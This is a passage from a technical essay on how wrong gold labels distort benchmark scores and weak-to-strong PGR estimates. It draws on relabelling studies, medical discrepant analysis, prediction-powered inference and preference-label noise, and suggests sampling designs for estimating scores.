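Relabelling can also show that answers marked correct were wrong. In Guo's rescoring of ImageNet-Hard, 13% of the best model's successes became errors because the object named by both the label and the model was not in the picture. When Guo added the new labels but still accepted the old ones, the model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. That rule cannot lower a score, because it still counts these shared errors as correct.

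In the word-sense study, Philippov and colleagues scored the same answers under the old and new labels, so correction rates can be compared directly. Answers that changed from wrong to right are corrections, and those that changed from right to wrong are errors shared with the old labels. ConSeC and BEM are older systems trained for this task on human labels, while the other two models were only prompted.

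| Model | Gave the new label | Repeated the old label | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 (90%) | 5 (2%) | 16 (8%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 (84%) | 17 (8%) | 17 (8%) |
| ConSeC | 113 (54%) | 79 (37%) | 19 (9%) |
| BEM | 95 (45%) | 79 (37%) | 37 (18%) |

GPT-5.5's rate is high partly because its own variants chose which labels to review. Claude Fable 5 came out after the labels were chosen, so its 84% is better evidence, although an older Claude model answered 18 of the 211 items for it. ConSeC and BEM repeated more than a third of the wrong labels, as expected if they had learned annotators' habits from their training data.

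Philippov and colleagues found such a habit in the training data. They used GPT-5.5 to relabel all 226,036 items in SemCor, the standard training set for these systems, and its labels differed from the human ones on 21.3% of items. The human labels gave a word's first listed meaning 73.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.5. The researchers then retrained BEM, ConSeC and a third system on the new labels and changed nothing else. Measured against old human test labels that GPT-5.5 had not changed, all three systems improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points. The gain was 12 to 18 points on items where the right meaning was not the first one listed, and the systems did slightly worse on the rest.

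Although nobody adjudicated the 21.3%, this is good evidence that many of them were corrections, but it does not show how many. Labels from a single model are also more uniform than labels from many people, which may make them easier to learn from. The gains roughly doubled on the version of the test that other researchers had corrected, which suggests that errors in the test labels had hidden some of the improvement. Part of that increase occurred because the corrected version leaves out words with only one listed meaning, on which no system could improve.

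Shared errors are easier to see in speech recognition, because a listener can often hear that the transcript is wrong. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of recordings from the European Parliament. Its transcripts often leave out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President". The researchers found 1,113 probable transcript errors by looking for places where a panel of four of these models agreed on a change to the transcript, and human annotations confirmed 93% of them. The six models with the best scores reproduced 18% to 30% of these errors. The other five reproduced 10% or less. These five include the whole panel, and the researchers scored each panel member on the errors that the other three agreed on.

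The errors affect about 3% of the words in the reference transcripts. Reproducing 18–30% of them therefore improves a model's word error rate by very roughly 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with at most 0.3 for the other models. The worst of the top six models leads the best of the rest by only about 0.7 points, so reproducing these errors could account for a good part of that lead.

Several of the top models mostly transcribed the same words correctly when a synthetic voice unlike the benchmark's speakers read them. For some, adding a few seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a real recording had the same effect. These models can evidently recognize the missing words but leave them out when the audio resembles the benchmark. So a model can make the same errors as the annotators on the benchmark and still make few such errors on other audio.

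### How rankings change

Correcting labels changes rankings most when the models compared learned in different ways. Nahum and colleagues scored nine models on their four datasets before and after correcting the labels. Seven were prompted, and two were versions of DeBERTa, a smaller language model, trained on other items from the same datasets with the original labels.

| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on corrected labels | Rank by ROC AUC |
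|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | prompt | 73% | 83% | 3rd, then 1st |
| PaLM 2 | prompt | 71% | 81% | 6th, then 3rd |
| Mistral v0.3 | prompt | 62% | 68% | 8th, then 7th |
| DeBERTa with earlier training on related tasks | original labels | 87% | 87% | 1st, then 2nd |
| DeBERTa | original labels | 76% | 73% | 2nd, then 8th |

With 13.1% of the labels wrong, these changes imply that GPT-4 gave the correct answer on nearly 90% of the mislabelled items, Mistral on about 70% and plain DeBERTa on about 40%. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had an advantage because the researchers reviewed only the labels that those two models jointly rejected. Mistral was not used to select labels for review, but it still gained 6 points.

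Nahum and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa had learned how often "consistent" appears in the flawed labels. It answered "consistent" on 35% of the correctly labelled items, where 36% were in fact consistent, and on 36% of the wrongly labelled items, where 58% were. This is a cruder kind of systematic noise than a specific misunderstanding, but it still raised the model's score on the original test.

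The word-sense rankings changed similarly. On the benchmark's original labels, a specialised system called SANDWiCH scored 86.6%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 85.6% and GPT-5.5 at 85.4%. On the latest labels, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% and Claude Fable 5 95.2%, while SANDWiCH fell to 85.2%, behind five general-purpose models that it had previously beaten. Distinctions between very close meanings explain much of the change. When Philippov and colleagues merged such meanings, the last round of corrections raised GPT-5.5's score by 1.3 points instead of 3.8.

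Guo found much smaller changes in rank on ImageNet-Hard, where no top-ten model moved by more than two places. Most of the 103 classifiers had been trained on ImageNet's own labels, so they had probably developed similar tendencies. Correcting the labels still changed the gaps between different kinds of model. On the original labels, 22 models that had not been trained on ImageNet's labels fell 12.5 points below the accuracy predicted from their ordinary ImageNet scores. On the corrected labels, the shortfall was 8.4 points.

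### What this means for PGR

No published study appears to have recalculated PGR on adjudicated labels. In recent work, for example, Lang and colleagues still train the supervisor and ceiling on labels they call "ground truth". It is therefore unknown whether real weak-to-strong students correct more wrong labels than their ceilings do.

The relabelling studies make this plausible. DeBERTa, BEM and ConSeC were trained on human labels for the task, as a strong ceiling is, and they repeated many of the labels' errors. The prompted models had no such training and corrected most of the wrong labels. A student falls somewhere between the two groups, because gold labels influence it only through its supervisor.

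The word-sense figures illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a supervisor, student and ceiling score 70%, 80% and 90% on the old labels, for a PGR of 0.5. If correcting the labels changed these scores as it changed those of BEM, GPT-5.5 and ConSeC respectively, the new scores would be about 70.4%, 83.8% and 90.7%. PGR would rise to 0.66, although the corrections affect only 4.3% of the labels. A real student would probably gain less, because GPT-5.5 helped choose which labels to review and had no weak supervisor to imitate.

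The correction for one dataset cannot be applied to another. When a model contradicted a label, the model was right 62% of the time on BEGIN and 28% of the time on PAWS, even though the models and reviewers were the same. Assuming that the model is always right, or that the label is, would therefore misjudge most disagreements on one of the two datasets.

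## How to estimate the score when no label set is fully reliable

If a researcher can recheck 200 labels, choosing the items where the strong student contradicts the gold label will give a misleading measure of accuracy. It is an efficient way to find wrong labels, since relabelling studies have found so many among those items.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Suppose a yes/no test has 1,000 items and the student contradicts the gold label on 200 of them. Careful judges recheck those 200 and find that the gold label is wrong on 80. With those 80 added to the 800 matches, the student seems to have 880 right answers. But nobody rechecked the matches. If the student and the gold label are both wrong on 40 of them, the student's true score is 840, which is 40 more than the original score and 40 less than the revised one.

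PGR can suffer more, because the judges looked only where the student disagreed. In this invented example, 120 gold labels are wrong, the 80 that the judges found and the 40 that they did not:

| | Score on original labels | Score after rechecking the student's disagreements | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 700 | 720 | 700 |
| Strong student | 800 | 880 | 840 |
| Strong ceiling | 900 | 880 | 884 |
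| PGR | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The ceiling also corrected 22 wrong labels that the student had repeated, but these are not counted as correct because no judge looked at those items. The 50 wrong labels that the ceiling repeated and the student corrected are counted as errors for the ceiling. The student therefore appears to have caught up with the ceiling when it has closed only about three quarters of the gap.

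Published relabelling studies often recheck only the labels that their models disagree with. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label as the gold label, without rechecking it, for the 458 of their 640 items where their models agreed with it. The models' joint answers are about 85% accurate against the corrected labels, but they would be about 81% accurate if 5% of the 458 unchecked labels were also wrong.

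### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued over the same shortcut in the 1990s. New tests could detect the DNA of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, and were potentially better at finding infections than the reference method, which was to grow the bacterium in cell culture. If the new test was positive and the culture negative, the culture might have missed an infection. In a method called discrepant analysis, researchers ran a further test on such specimens, changed the reference result where the further test contradicted it, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this makes the new test look better than it is, even when the further test is perfect. In a 1998 paper subtitled "When two wrongs don't make a right", Miller also criticized the method.

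The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, advises against using a tie-breaker only on the cases where a test and its reference disagree. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes an example with 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect reference agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect tie-breaker matches the new test in eight of the nine disagreements, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But the new test and the reference are both wrong on seven of the 211 patients they agree about, so the new test is right for only 96.4% of all 220 patients.

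Agreement can only rise under this procedure, because it rechecks the disputes and leaves the existing agreements alone. The FDA notes that even settling disputes by coin flip would raise agreement. If the judges in the 1,000-item example had flipped a coin for each of the 200 disputes, they would have overturned about 100 gold labels and raised the student's score to about 900. A higher score after such a recheck is therefore not evidence that the student is better than its original score suggested.

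*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) compared the bias of discrepant analysis with the bias from simply trusting the culture. Discrepant analysis was generally less biased for specificity, the share of uninfected people whom the new test clears. For sensitivity, the share of infected people whom the new test detects, the result depended critically on whether the culture ever gave a false positive. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) concluded that which estimate is closer to the truth depends on the circumstances. A researcher who rechecks only disagreements cannot tell from the results which one is closer.

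Some test developers now investigate disputed results without using the findings to recalculate the test's performance. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* does this for a test for infected joints, and reports what the investigation found.

In the 200 rechecked disputes, the gold label was right 120 times and the student 80 times, so the gold labels are right on 40 more items overall than the student is. The unchecked items cannot change this difference, because the student and the gold label agree on them and are either both right or both wrong. These items cancel out, which also makes it possible to estimate PGR from a fairly small number of rechecks.

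### Sampling the items on which the models differ

PGR depends on only two gaps, student minus supervisor and ceiling minus supervisor. When all three models give the same answer to an item, that item adds nothing to either gap, whatever the true answer is, so the judges can skip it. They still need to judge items where the student matches the gold label and another model does not, which discrepant analysis wrongly skips.

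For a yes/no test, the procedure is:

1. Run all three models on the test and set aside the items on which they agree.
2. Sort the remaining items by which model stands alone against the other two.
3. Draw a random sample from each group, regardless of the gold labels.
4. Have judges answer the sampled items from scratch, without seeing the gold label, any model's answer or the group. Mixing in some of the unanimous items keeps the judges from assuming that every item is a trick question.
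5. Scale each group's result up to the size of the group, add up the two gaps and divide.

In the 1,000-item example, the models agree on 630 items and differ on 370. Suppose the judges recheck 50 from each group:

| Model that stands alone | Items | Rechecked | Lone model right | Student minus supervisor | Ceiling minus supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 170 | 50 | 4 | +142.8 | +142.8 |
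| Student | 70 | 50 | 24 | −2.8 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 130 | 50 | 33 | 0 | +41.6 |
| Total | 370 | 150 | | 140.0 | 184.4 |

In the first row, the supervisor was right on 8% of the rechecked items, which scales up to 13.6 of the 170. The student and the ceiling were right on the other 156.4, which is 142.8 more than the supervisor. The estimated PGR, calculated without the gold labels, is 140.0/184.4 = 0.76, which is also the true value.

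The estimate still needs an interval, because another sample of 150 would have given a different result. The 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.89 for these 1,000 items. For new items of the same kind, it runs from about 0.58 to 0.94, since the 1,000 test items are themselves a sample. Even with perfect labels on all 1,000, the estimate for new items would be uncertain by about 0.13 either way. A simple way to get these intervals is to bootstrap, redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating PGR each time. If the interval for the gap between supervisor and ceiling includes zero, there may be no gap to recover, and the researchers should report the two gaps without the ratio.

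Some rechecks reduce the uncertainty more than others. When only the supervisor's answer differs, the student and ceiling agree, so a recheck changes both gaps by the same amount and barely changes the ratio. Most of the uncertainty comes from items where only the ceiling's answer differs. Rechecking 20, 50 and 80 items from the three groups, in the order of the table, would cut the margin for these 1,000 items from about 0.13 to 0.10 for the same amount of work.

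When there are more than two possible answers, the model that disagrees with the other two can be wrong without the other two being right. In that case, the judges record the right answer and the researchers score each model against it. Items on which all three models give different answers form a fourth group.

Estimating absolute accuracy takes more work because the unanimous items no longer cancel. Suppose the judges also recheck 100 of the 630 unanimous items and find that the models' shared answer is right on 96. That scales up to 604.8 right answers. The student's estimated right answers in the other three groups add 234.2, for an estimated accuracy of 83.9%, give or take about 3 points on this test. Hawkins and colleagues worked out a medical version of this design, which samples agreements as well as disputes. In their example with 3,000 specimens, 800 runs of an expensive definitive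 test gave the same precision as about 1,450 runs without sorting the specimens.

A new student changes the groups because it will differ from the other two models on some items that used to be unanimous. The old judgements remain usable, but the judges also need a sample of these items. Researchers who use the adjudicated items to choose between training methods need fresh items for the final estimate, because choosing on the old items favours the method that got lucky on them.

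### Adding cheap labels to a few careful ones

The design above throws the gold labels away, although most of them are right. Prediction-powered inference uses them without trusting them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for situations where careful measurements are scarce and a model's predictions are plentiful. The cheap labels provide a first estimate, and the careful ones show how far off it is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula that, in words, comes to this:

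estimate = λ × (average cheap score on the items without a careful label) + average of (careful score − λ × cheap score) on the items with one

The weight λ sets how much the cheap labels count. At λ = 0, they have no effect. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the cheap labels are biased, as long as the carefully labelled items are a random sample.

For the first of the two gaps, an item's score is +1 if only the student is right, −1 if only the supervisor is right, and 0 otherwise. The gold-label score uses the gold label to decide who is right, and the judged score uses the judges' answer. In the running example, the student and supervisor differ on 240 items, and the student is 100 ahead by the gold labels. Judges recheck a random 48 of the 240 and find six wrong labels that favoured the supervisor and two that favoured the student. Correcting each label moves the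 gap by 2, so the gold labels understate the student's lead by 8 in the sample, or by 40 when scaled up to all 240 items. With λ at 1 and an otherwise typical sample, the corrected gap is 140, which is the true gap.

A weight of 1 is a poor choice here, though. The gold labels are wrong on a sixth of these items, and compared with using the 48 careful labels alone, adding them at full weight makes the variance of the estimate about a third higher, while setting λ to about 0.4 makes it about a third lower. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness of the original method by choosing the weight from the data, so that poor predictions receive little weight. Researchers can estimate the second gap the same way and bootstrap the ratio.

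Sorting the items into groups also helps here. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) sampled separately from different groups of items and got substantially narrower intervals when they chose the groups and sample sizes well. For PGR, the groups could be based on both the lone model's output and the gold label, since a recheck is probably most useful where the gold label is least reliable.

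The original paper also reports intervals computed from the predictions without correction, and these missed the true value in every demonstration. An ordinary PGR interval calculated from gold labels has the same flaw, because it accounts for the limited number of test items but not for errors in the labels. Prediction-powered inference removes the gold labels' bias, but only relative to the careful labels, so any mistakes the judges share with the annotators remain.

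### Estimating accuracy from several imperfect labellers

Other statistical methods need no careful labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. In one example, five anaesthetists had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The calculation starts with a guess at each patient's true state, such as the majority view. It then counts how often each anaesthetist departs from those guesses, and uses the resulting error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable anaesthetists. These two steps repeat until the estimates stabilise.

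It may seem odd that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. The simplest case is a yes/no task on which each labeller is equally accurate on both classes. Define a labeller's skill as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If two labellers make their mistakes independently, then

2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = (skill of the first) × (skill of the second)

Three labellers form three pairs, and each pair gives one equation, which is enough to find the three skills. Suppose labellers A and B agree on 77% of items, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their skills are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. A's squared skill is 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81, so A's skill is 0.9 and A is right 95% of the time. The same calculation shows that B is right 80% of the time and C 70%. This assumes that all three do better than chance, since reversing all their answers would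 produce the same agreement rates.

If labellers can err more often on one class than on the other, there are seven unknowns to estimate for three labellers: two error rates each, plus the share of items whose true label is "yes". Three yes/no labels can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers, as many as there are unknowns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied this method to three radiologists who had each read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. They estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening of the lung lining, and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of those cases.

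Two labellers are enough if they label two sets of items with different shares of true "yes" answers. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, used two tests on two patient populations with different rates of disease. The results from each population supply three independent numbers, six in all, which matches the number of unknowns (four error rates and two disease rates). The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations. That assumption may fail for language tasks, where items from another source often differ in difficulty too.

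All these methods, in their standard form, assume that the labellers err independently given the truth. This means that once the true answer to an item is known, one labeller's mistake gives no information about whether another also made one. A strong student trained on its supervisor's labels violates this assumption because it has learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier example, the gold labels were perfect and an 80% accurate student had copied some mistakes from its 70% accurate supervisor. The formula for skill gives estimated accuracies of 93% for the student, 79% for the supervisor and 85% for the gold labels. The shared mistakes make the two models agree more often, so the formula overestimates both of them and underestimates the gold labels.

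Choosing other labellers from the experiment would not solve the problem, because the supervisor and ceiling both learned from the gold labels. Shared errors are also hard to detect. In Walter and Irwig's own example, the second radiologist was estimated to be the least accurate, but they point out that the data would also be consistent with correlated errors by the other two. Some later methods allow for dependent errors, but they need more data or further assumptions. The FDA warns that different such models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracy estimates, and it recommends reporting results for a range of them.

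These methods are more useful for combining the votes of several human judges who worked separately. Dawid and Skene's calculation can then give a careful judge more weight than a careless one, but it still cannot detect a false belief that all the judges share.

### Who can check a model that may know more

A blind sample and a good formula help little if the judges cannot work out the answers. The judges do not have to be perfect, because random errors leave PGR unchanged on average. Judges who repeat the original annotators' mistakes do more harm, even if they make fewer mistakes overall. Checking answers by a different method is therefore better than asking more people the same question in the same way.

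For some tasks, answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. A computer can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Test cases can show that a program is faulty, but passing them is weaker evidence that it is correct, because the cases may miss a fault or contain wrong expected results. Researchers can check a forecast once the outcome is known. Similarly, the FDA counts clinical follow-up among the methods that can establish whether a patient really had a condition. Waiting for the outcome causes delay, and for some questions the outcome never becomes known.

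Records from outside the item can serve the same purpose, as the bloggers' self-reported gender did for Wen and colleagues.

Most language tasks have no such check, so the labels have to come from experts with time and access to sources. The crowd workers who spent about five seconds on an ImageNet picture had little chance of finding an unfamiliar error. An expert who can look up the species, read the cited document or work through the calculation may settle a question they could not have answered from memory. Confirming an answer is often easier than finding it, so people have some ability to check a model that knows more than they do. For such cases, the FDA suggests that an expert panel agree on the criteria for a right answer, independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects specimens. The equivalent here is to write the labelling rules before looking at the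 models' answers.

When the student has knowledge that the judges lack, its answer may rest on something that blind judges overlook but would recognise as decisive if someone pointed it out. One compromise is to have the judges record a blind judgement first, then show them the competing answers in random order, with the evidence for each and no indication of where the answers came from, and have them record a second judgement. If PGR differs greatly between the two rounds, either the judges missed something in the first or the models' arguments misled them in the second, and the researchers should find out which before choosing a figure.

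Judges should also be allowed to say they cannot decide. Dropping the undecided items would bias the estimate if they tend to be harder. Researchers can instead calculate PGR twice, counting the undecided items first one way and then the other, an approach borrowed from the FDA's advice on unclear test results. Suppose that, of the 50 rechecked items on which the ceiling stood alone, the judges found the ceiling right on 30 and wrong on 14, and could not decide on six. PGR would then lie between 0.70 and 0.83, before allowing for sampling error. Items that have no true answer need separate treatment, since more time or better sources would not settle them.

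Researchers can measure the judges' errors by including items with independently known answers, and correcting for those errors can change the estimate substantially. Guo had one annotator check the ImageNet-Hard images that came from sources other than ImageNet. The annotator found wrong labels on 41% of them, and Guo raised the estimate to 57% after accounting for label errors the annotator tended to miss.

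### Strong models as judges

A strong language model is an obvious candidate for judge because it is much cheaper than an expert and may know more. But if it learned from similar text or training data, it can share the student's misconceptions and count them as corrections. In the running example, the student was right on 33 of the 70 items where it stood alone, or 47%. If a model judge marked it right on 80% of those items and judged everything else correctly, PGR would be 1.01 instead of 0.76. A judge from another developer may reduce the problem, but it also learned from human text.

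Medical researchers have faced a similar problem. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reviews studies of a stomach-infection test based on PCR, a technique that copies DNA until there is enough to detect. Four of the studies used other PCR tests to settle disputed results. The review did not treat these as independent checks, because one PCR method would be expected to agree with another. The other PCR tests generally supported the new test when it alone had found an infection, but they more often supported the older methods when only those had found one, so the shared technique did not determine every result.

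Model judges can also accept existing labels too readily. Guo's two model judges found most of the wrong labels on ImageNet images that earlier classifiers had failed on, but missed almost all of the wrong labels on ImageNet-A. A judge's record on one set of items may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on another.

Prediction-powered inference offers a safer use for such a judge. The model labels all the items on which the supervisor, student and ceiling differ, and people or formal checks supply careful answers for a random sample of them. If the model favours the student, we can use the sample to estimate by how much and correct the score. The interval is then centred using the careful answers, and the model's labels make it narrower where they are accurate.

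## Human preferences as gold labels

In preference data, a gold label records which of two replies a person chose, and people often disagree about the same pair. In two weak-to-strong studies that used such labels, strong students at OpenAI in 2023 usually recovered about a tenth of the performance gap, while AI agents at Anthropic in 2026 found a method that recovered almost all of it.

### How a reward model learns from choices

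A reward model gives each reply a score. Developers train it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, along with a record of which reply a person chose. Le and colleagues use the usual formula, which comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

probability that a person chooses reply A = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If 70% of annotators choose A, the best fit is a lead of about 0.85, which gives a probability of 70%. The model therefore learns how popular a reply is among the people who labelled the data.

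The weak-to-strong setup is the same as for other tasks. A model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it scores the annotator's chosen reply higher, so random guessing gets 50%.

### How often two people choose the same reply

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) says that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, meaning that they disagree with the ground truth, for example with what experts prefer. It takes the figure from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which measured something else.

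Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people to compare replies from six chatbots to 80 questions. Most were graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than crowd workers. On the first reply in each conversation, two people agreed 81% of the time when both had picked a winner, and 63% of the time when ties counted as a third option. The corresponding disagreement rates, 19% and 37%, come from comparing similar people with each other rather than with a better reference.

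The 37% figure also overstates how sharply people disagreed. The vote counts imply that about two thirds of these disagreements were between someone who picked a winner and someone who called a tie. Two people picked opposite winners in only about 13% of all comparisons.

The 19% is how often two annotators disagree, which is different from how often they are wrong. Suppose one reply is always better and annotators pick the worse one by mistake, independently and equally often. If each is wrong about 11% of the time, two of them will disagree on 19% of pairs. But the same 19% could arise without any mistakes if annotators all agree on 62% of pairs and are evenly divided on the other 38%.

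These two explanations put different limits on a model's score. A model that always predicted the majority choice would match a single annotator's label 89% of the time if the disagreements came from mistakes, but only 81% if they came from divided opinion, because any prediction matches the label only half the time on pairs where opinion is evenly split. Asking more people would show which explanation is closer to the truth. The majority votes of two separate five-person panels would agree on about 98% of pairs if the cause is mistakes, but still on only 81% if it is divided opinion.

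Some pairs are much harder to judge than others. Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its agreement with people rose from 70% when the two chatbots were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. Label noise is therefore probably concentrated in close comparisons. One remedy is to keep only the labels that annotators are sure of. Anthropic does this in TASTE, which tests whether models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer, and includes only labels given with "strong" confidence. This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves fewer of the cases that experts find hard to decide.

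GPT-4 matched people's choices 85% of the time, more often than people matched each other. Zheng and colleagues conclude that its judgements are close to those of the majority, which is plausible because a good guess at the majority view can match individuals better than they match one another. However, the 85% figure excludes pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the replies, and these were probably harder than average.

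When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues think that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But a well-written argument can also persuade people to abandon a good choice. In the same study, GPT-4 with the standard prompt accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions. A fair test would have let people reconsider without knowing what GPT-4 had said.

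### Predicting a choice or judging an answer

A reward model could be meant either to predict which reply a particular annotator chose or to judge which reply is better. Suppose someone asks how to wash a wool jumper. One reply is curt and correct. The other is friendly and detailed but recommends very hot water, which would shrink the jumper. The annotator, who knows little about wool, chooses the friendly reply. A model meant to predict that choice should pick the same reply, but one meant to judge quality should pick the curt reply, contradicting the label.

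If the aim is to predict the annotator's choice, then unless the annotator clicked the wrong button, the gold label is right and a student that disagrees with it is wrong. The label is only evidence if the aim is to find the better reply, so a student can correct it. PGR is the same in both cases because it counts only matches with the label. If both replies give good advice and differ only in warmth, the choice is a matter of taste, so there might be nothing to correct.

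Zhou and Li (2026) point out in *RMGAP* that reward-model benchmarks usually assume everyone shares the same taste. They built a test of 1,097 items, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, in which different prompts call for different preferences. The best of 24 reward models picked the right reply from a set of candidates only 49.27% of the time. This suggests current reward models are much better at learning a general taste than at working out what a particular user wants. When the prompt makes the user's preference clear, the item still has a true answer, and a model can correct a label that doesn't reflect that preference.

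The datasets in weak-to-strong experiments also differ in whose preferences they record. Of the three helpfulness datasets Le and colleagues used, Anthropic Helpful contains people's choices between two replies, and HelpSteer3 contains graded preferences from several annotators. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so when a student's prediction differs from one of these labels, it differs from another model's judgment.

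Preferences about reply length differ between datasets. The preferred reply was the longer one in 56–59% of pairs in the three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34–43% of pairs in three harmlessness datasets. A model that always chose the longer reply would score 59% on Anthropic Helpful and 34% on RAIL, one of the harmlessness datasets. Neither pattern is necessarily a mistake, since a full answer is often more helpful and a brief refusal is often safer. But a model that learns such a pattern can raise its score without assessing what the replies say.

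### The reward-modelling results of 2023

Burns and colleagues used a mixture of the datasets that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's reward models on. Accuracy was low throughout, roughly 60–72%, even for models trained directly on the human choices. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered half of the gap, and this difference still needs explaining.

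As on the language tasks, students began to fit their supervisors' mistakes during training. Stopping at the best moment, which requires gold labels to identify, would have added about 5 percentage points to PGR. Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which each model in a series supervises the next larger one. This helped on chess puzzles but not on reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the task may not be salient to a pretrained model, meaning the model has no ready-made representation of it. A model that has read millions of reviews has probably learned to distinguish praise from complaint, but it has had much less reason to learn which of two chatbot replies one of OpenAI's annotators would choose.

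They tested this with the extra round of training on unrated ChatGPT conversations, both good and bad, which raised PGR by roughly 10–20%. Combining this training with stopping at the best moment made the results competitive with those on the language tasks and chess. They still list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

### Whether noisy labels explain the low score

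Preference labels are noisy, but random errors in the test labels leave PGR unchanged on average, so those errors are unlikely to explain the low PGR.

The scores also limit how much random noise the labels can contain. If 37% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect model would be expected to score only 63%, but the best ceiling models in Burns and colleagues' paper scored about 72%. So no more than about 28% of the labels can be wrong at random.

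Random errors in the training labels are not a convincing explanation either. Gao and colleagues added known amounts of noise to preferences, then trained chat and summarisation models on them. They measured how often a reward model preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's. When less than 30% of the preferences were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Their "gold" standard was a reward model trained on human choices, so the experiment shows how added noise affects training but not how noisy the original choices were.

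Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result under simplified assumptions about how a model represents text. If the preferred and rejected replies are easy to tell apart and there are enough examples, a model can keep its error rate near zero even when random errors affect almost half of the labels. Close comparisons need far more examples. ChatGPT's data may contain many close comparisons, so random noise in the training labels could have lowered the ceiling's accuracy on it. But a lower ceiling narrows the gap, which tends to raise PGR.

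Annotators' habits could lower PGR if the ceiling learned them and the student did not. In the invented example below, annotators mislabelled 100 of 1,000 pairs because they liked a confident tone and missed factual mistakes.

| Model | Right on the 900 correctly labelled pairs | Right on the 100 mislabelled pairs | Score on gold labels | Better reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 560 | 50 | 610 | 610 |
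| Strong student | 580 | 60 | 620 | 640 |
| Strong ceiling | 630 | 20 | 710 | 650 |

Measured PGR is 10/100 = 0.10, about what Burns and colleagues found, while true PGR is 30/40 = 0.75. The student is almost as good as the ceiling at choosing the better reply, but it hasn't learned that these annotators are swayed by a confident tone.

This could happen, but to produce the numbers in the table, the habit would have to be too subtle for the small model to learn but learnable for the large one. The supervisor also trained on human choices, and a small model can easily learn a crude habit, such as favouring long replies. It would then pass that habit on to the student.

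In newer experiments, Le and colleagues trained models on one preference dataset and tested them on others, which provides an indirect test. If a ceiling leads its supervisor because it learned one set of annotators' habits, the lead should shrink on other annotators' data. Instead, the lead mostly grew. Averaged over two model families and the three helpfulness datasets, it was 2.5 points on the dataset both models were trained on and 4.5 points on the others. The one clear exception was a Qwen ceiling trained on HelpSteer3, which led its supervisor by 3.5 points on HelpSteer3 but trailed it by 1 point on Anthropic Helpful.

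The ceilings did learn patterns specific to their own dataset. On average, a strong model trained on another dataset's gold labels scored 5.2 points lower than one trained on the tested dataset's own. But the supervisors seem to have depended even more on such patterns, which is the opposite of what the habit explanation requires. The evidence is limited because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the length and style of the replies, as Le and colleagues point out. The comparison also would not reveal a weakness shared by annotators everywhere, such as being impressed by confidence, because it would help the ceiling on every dataset.

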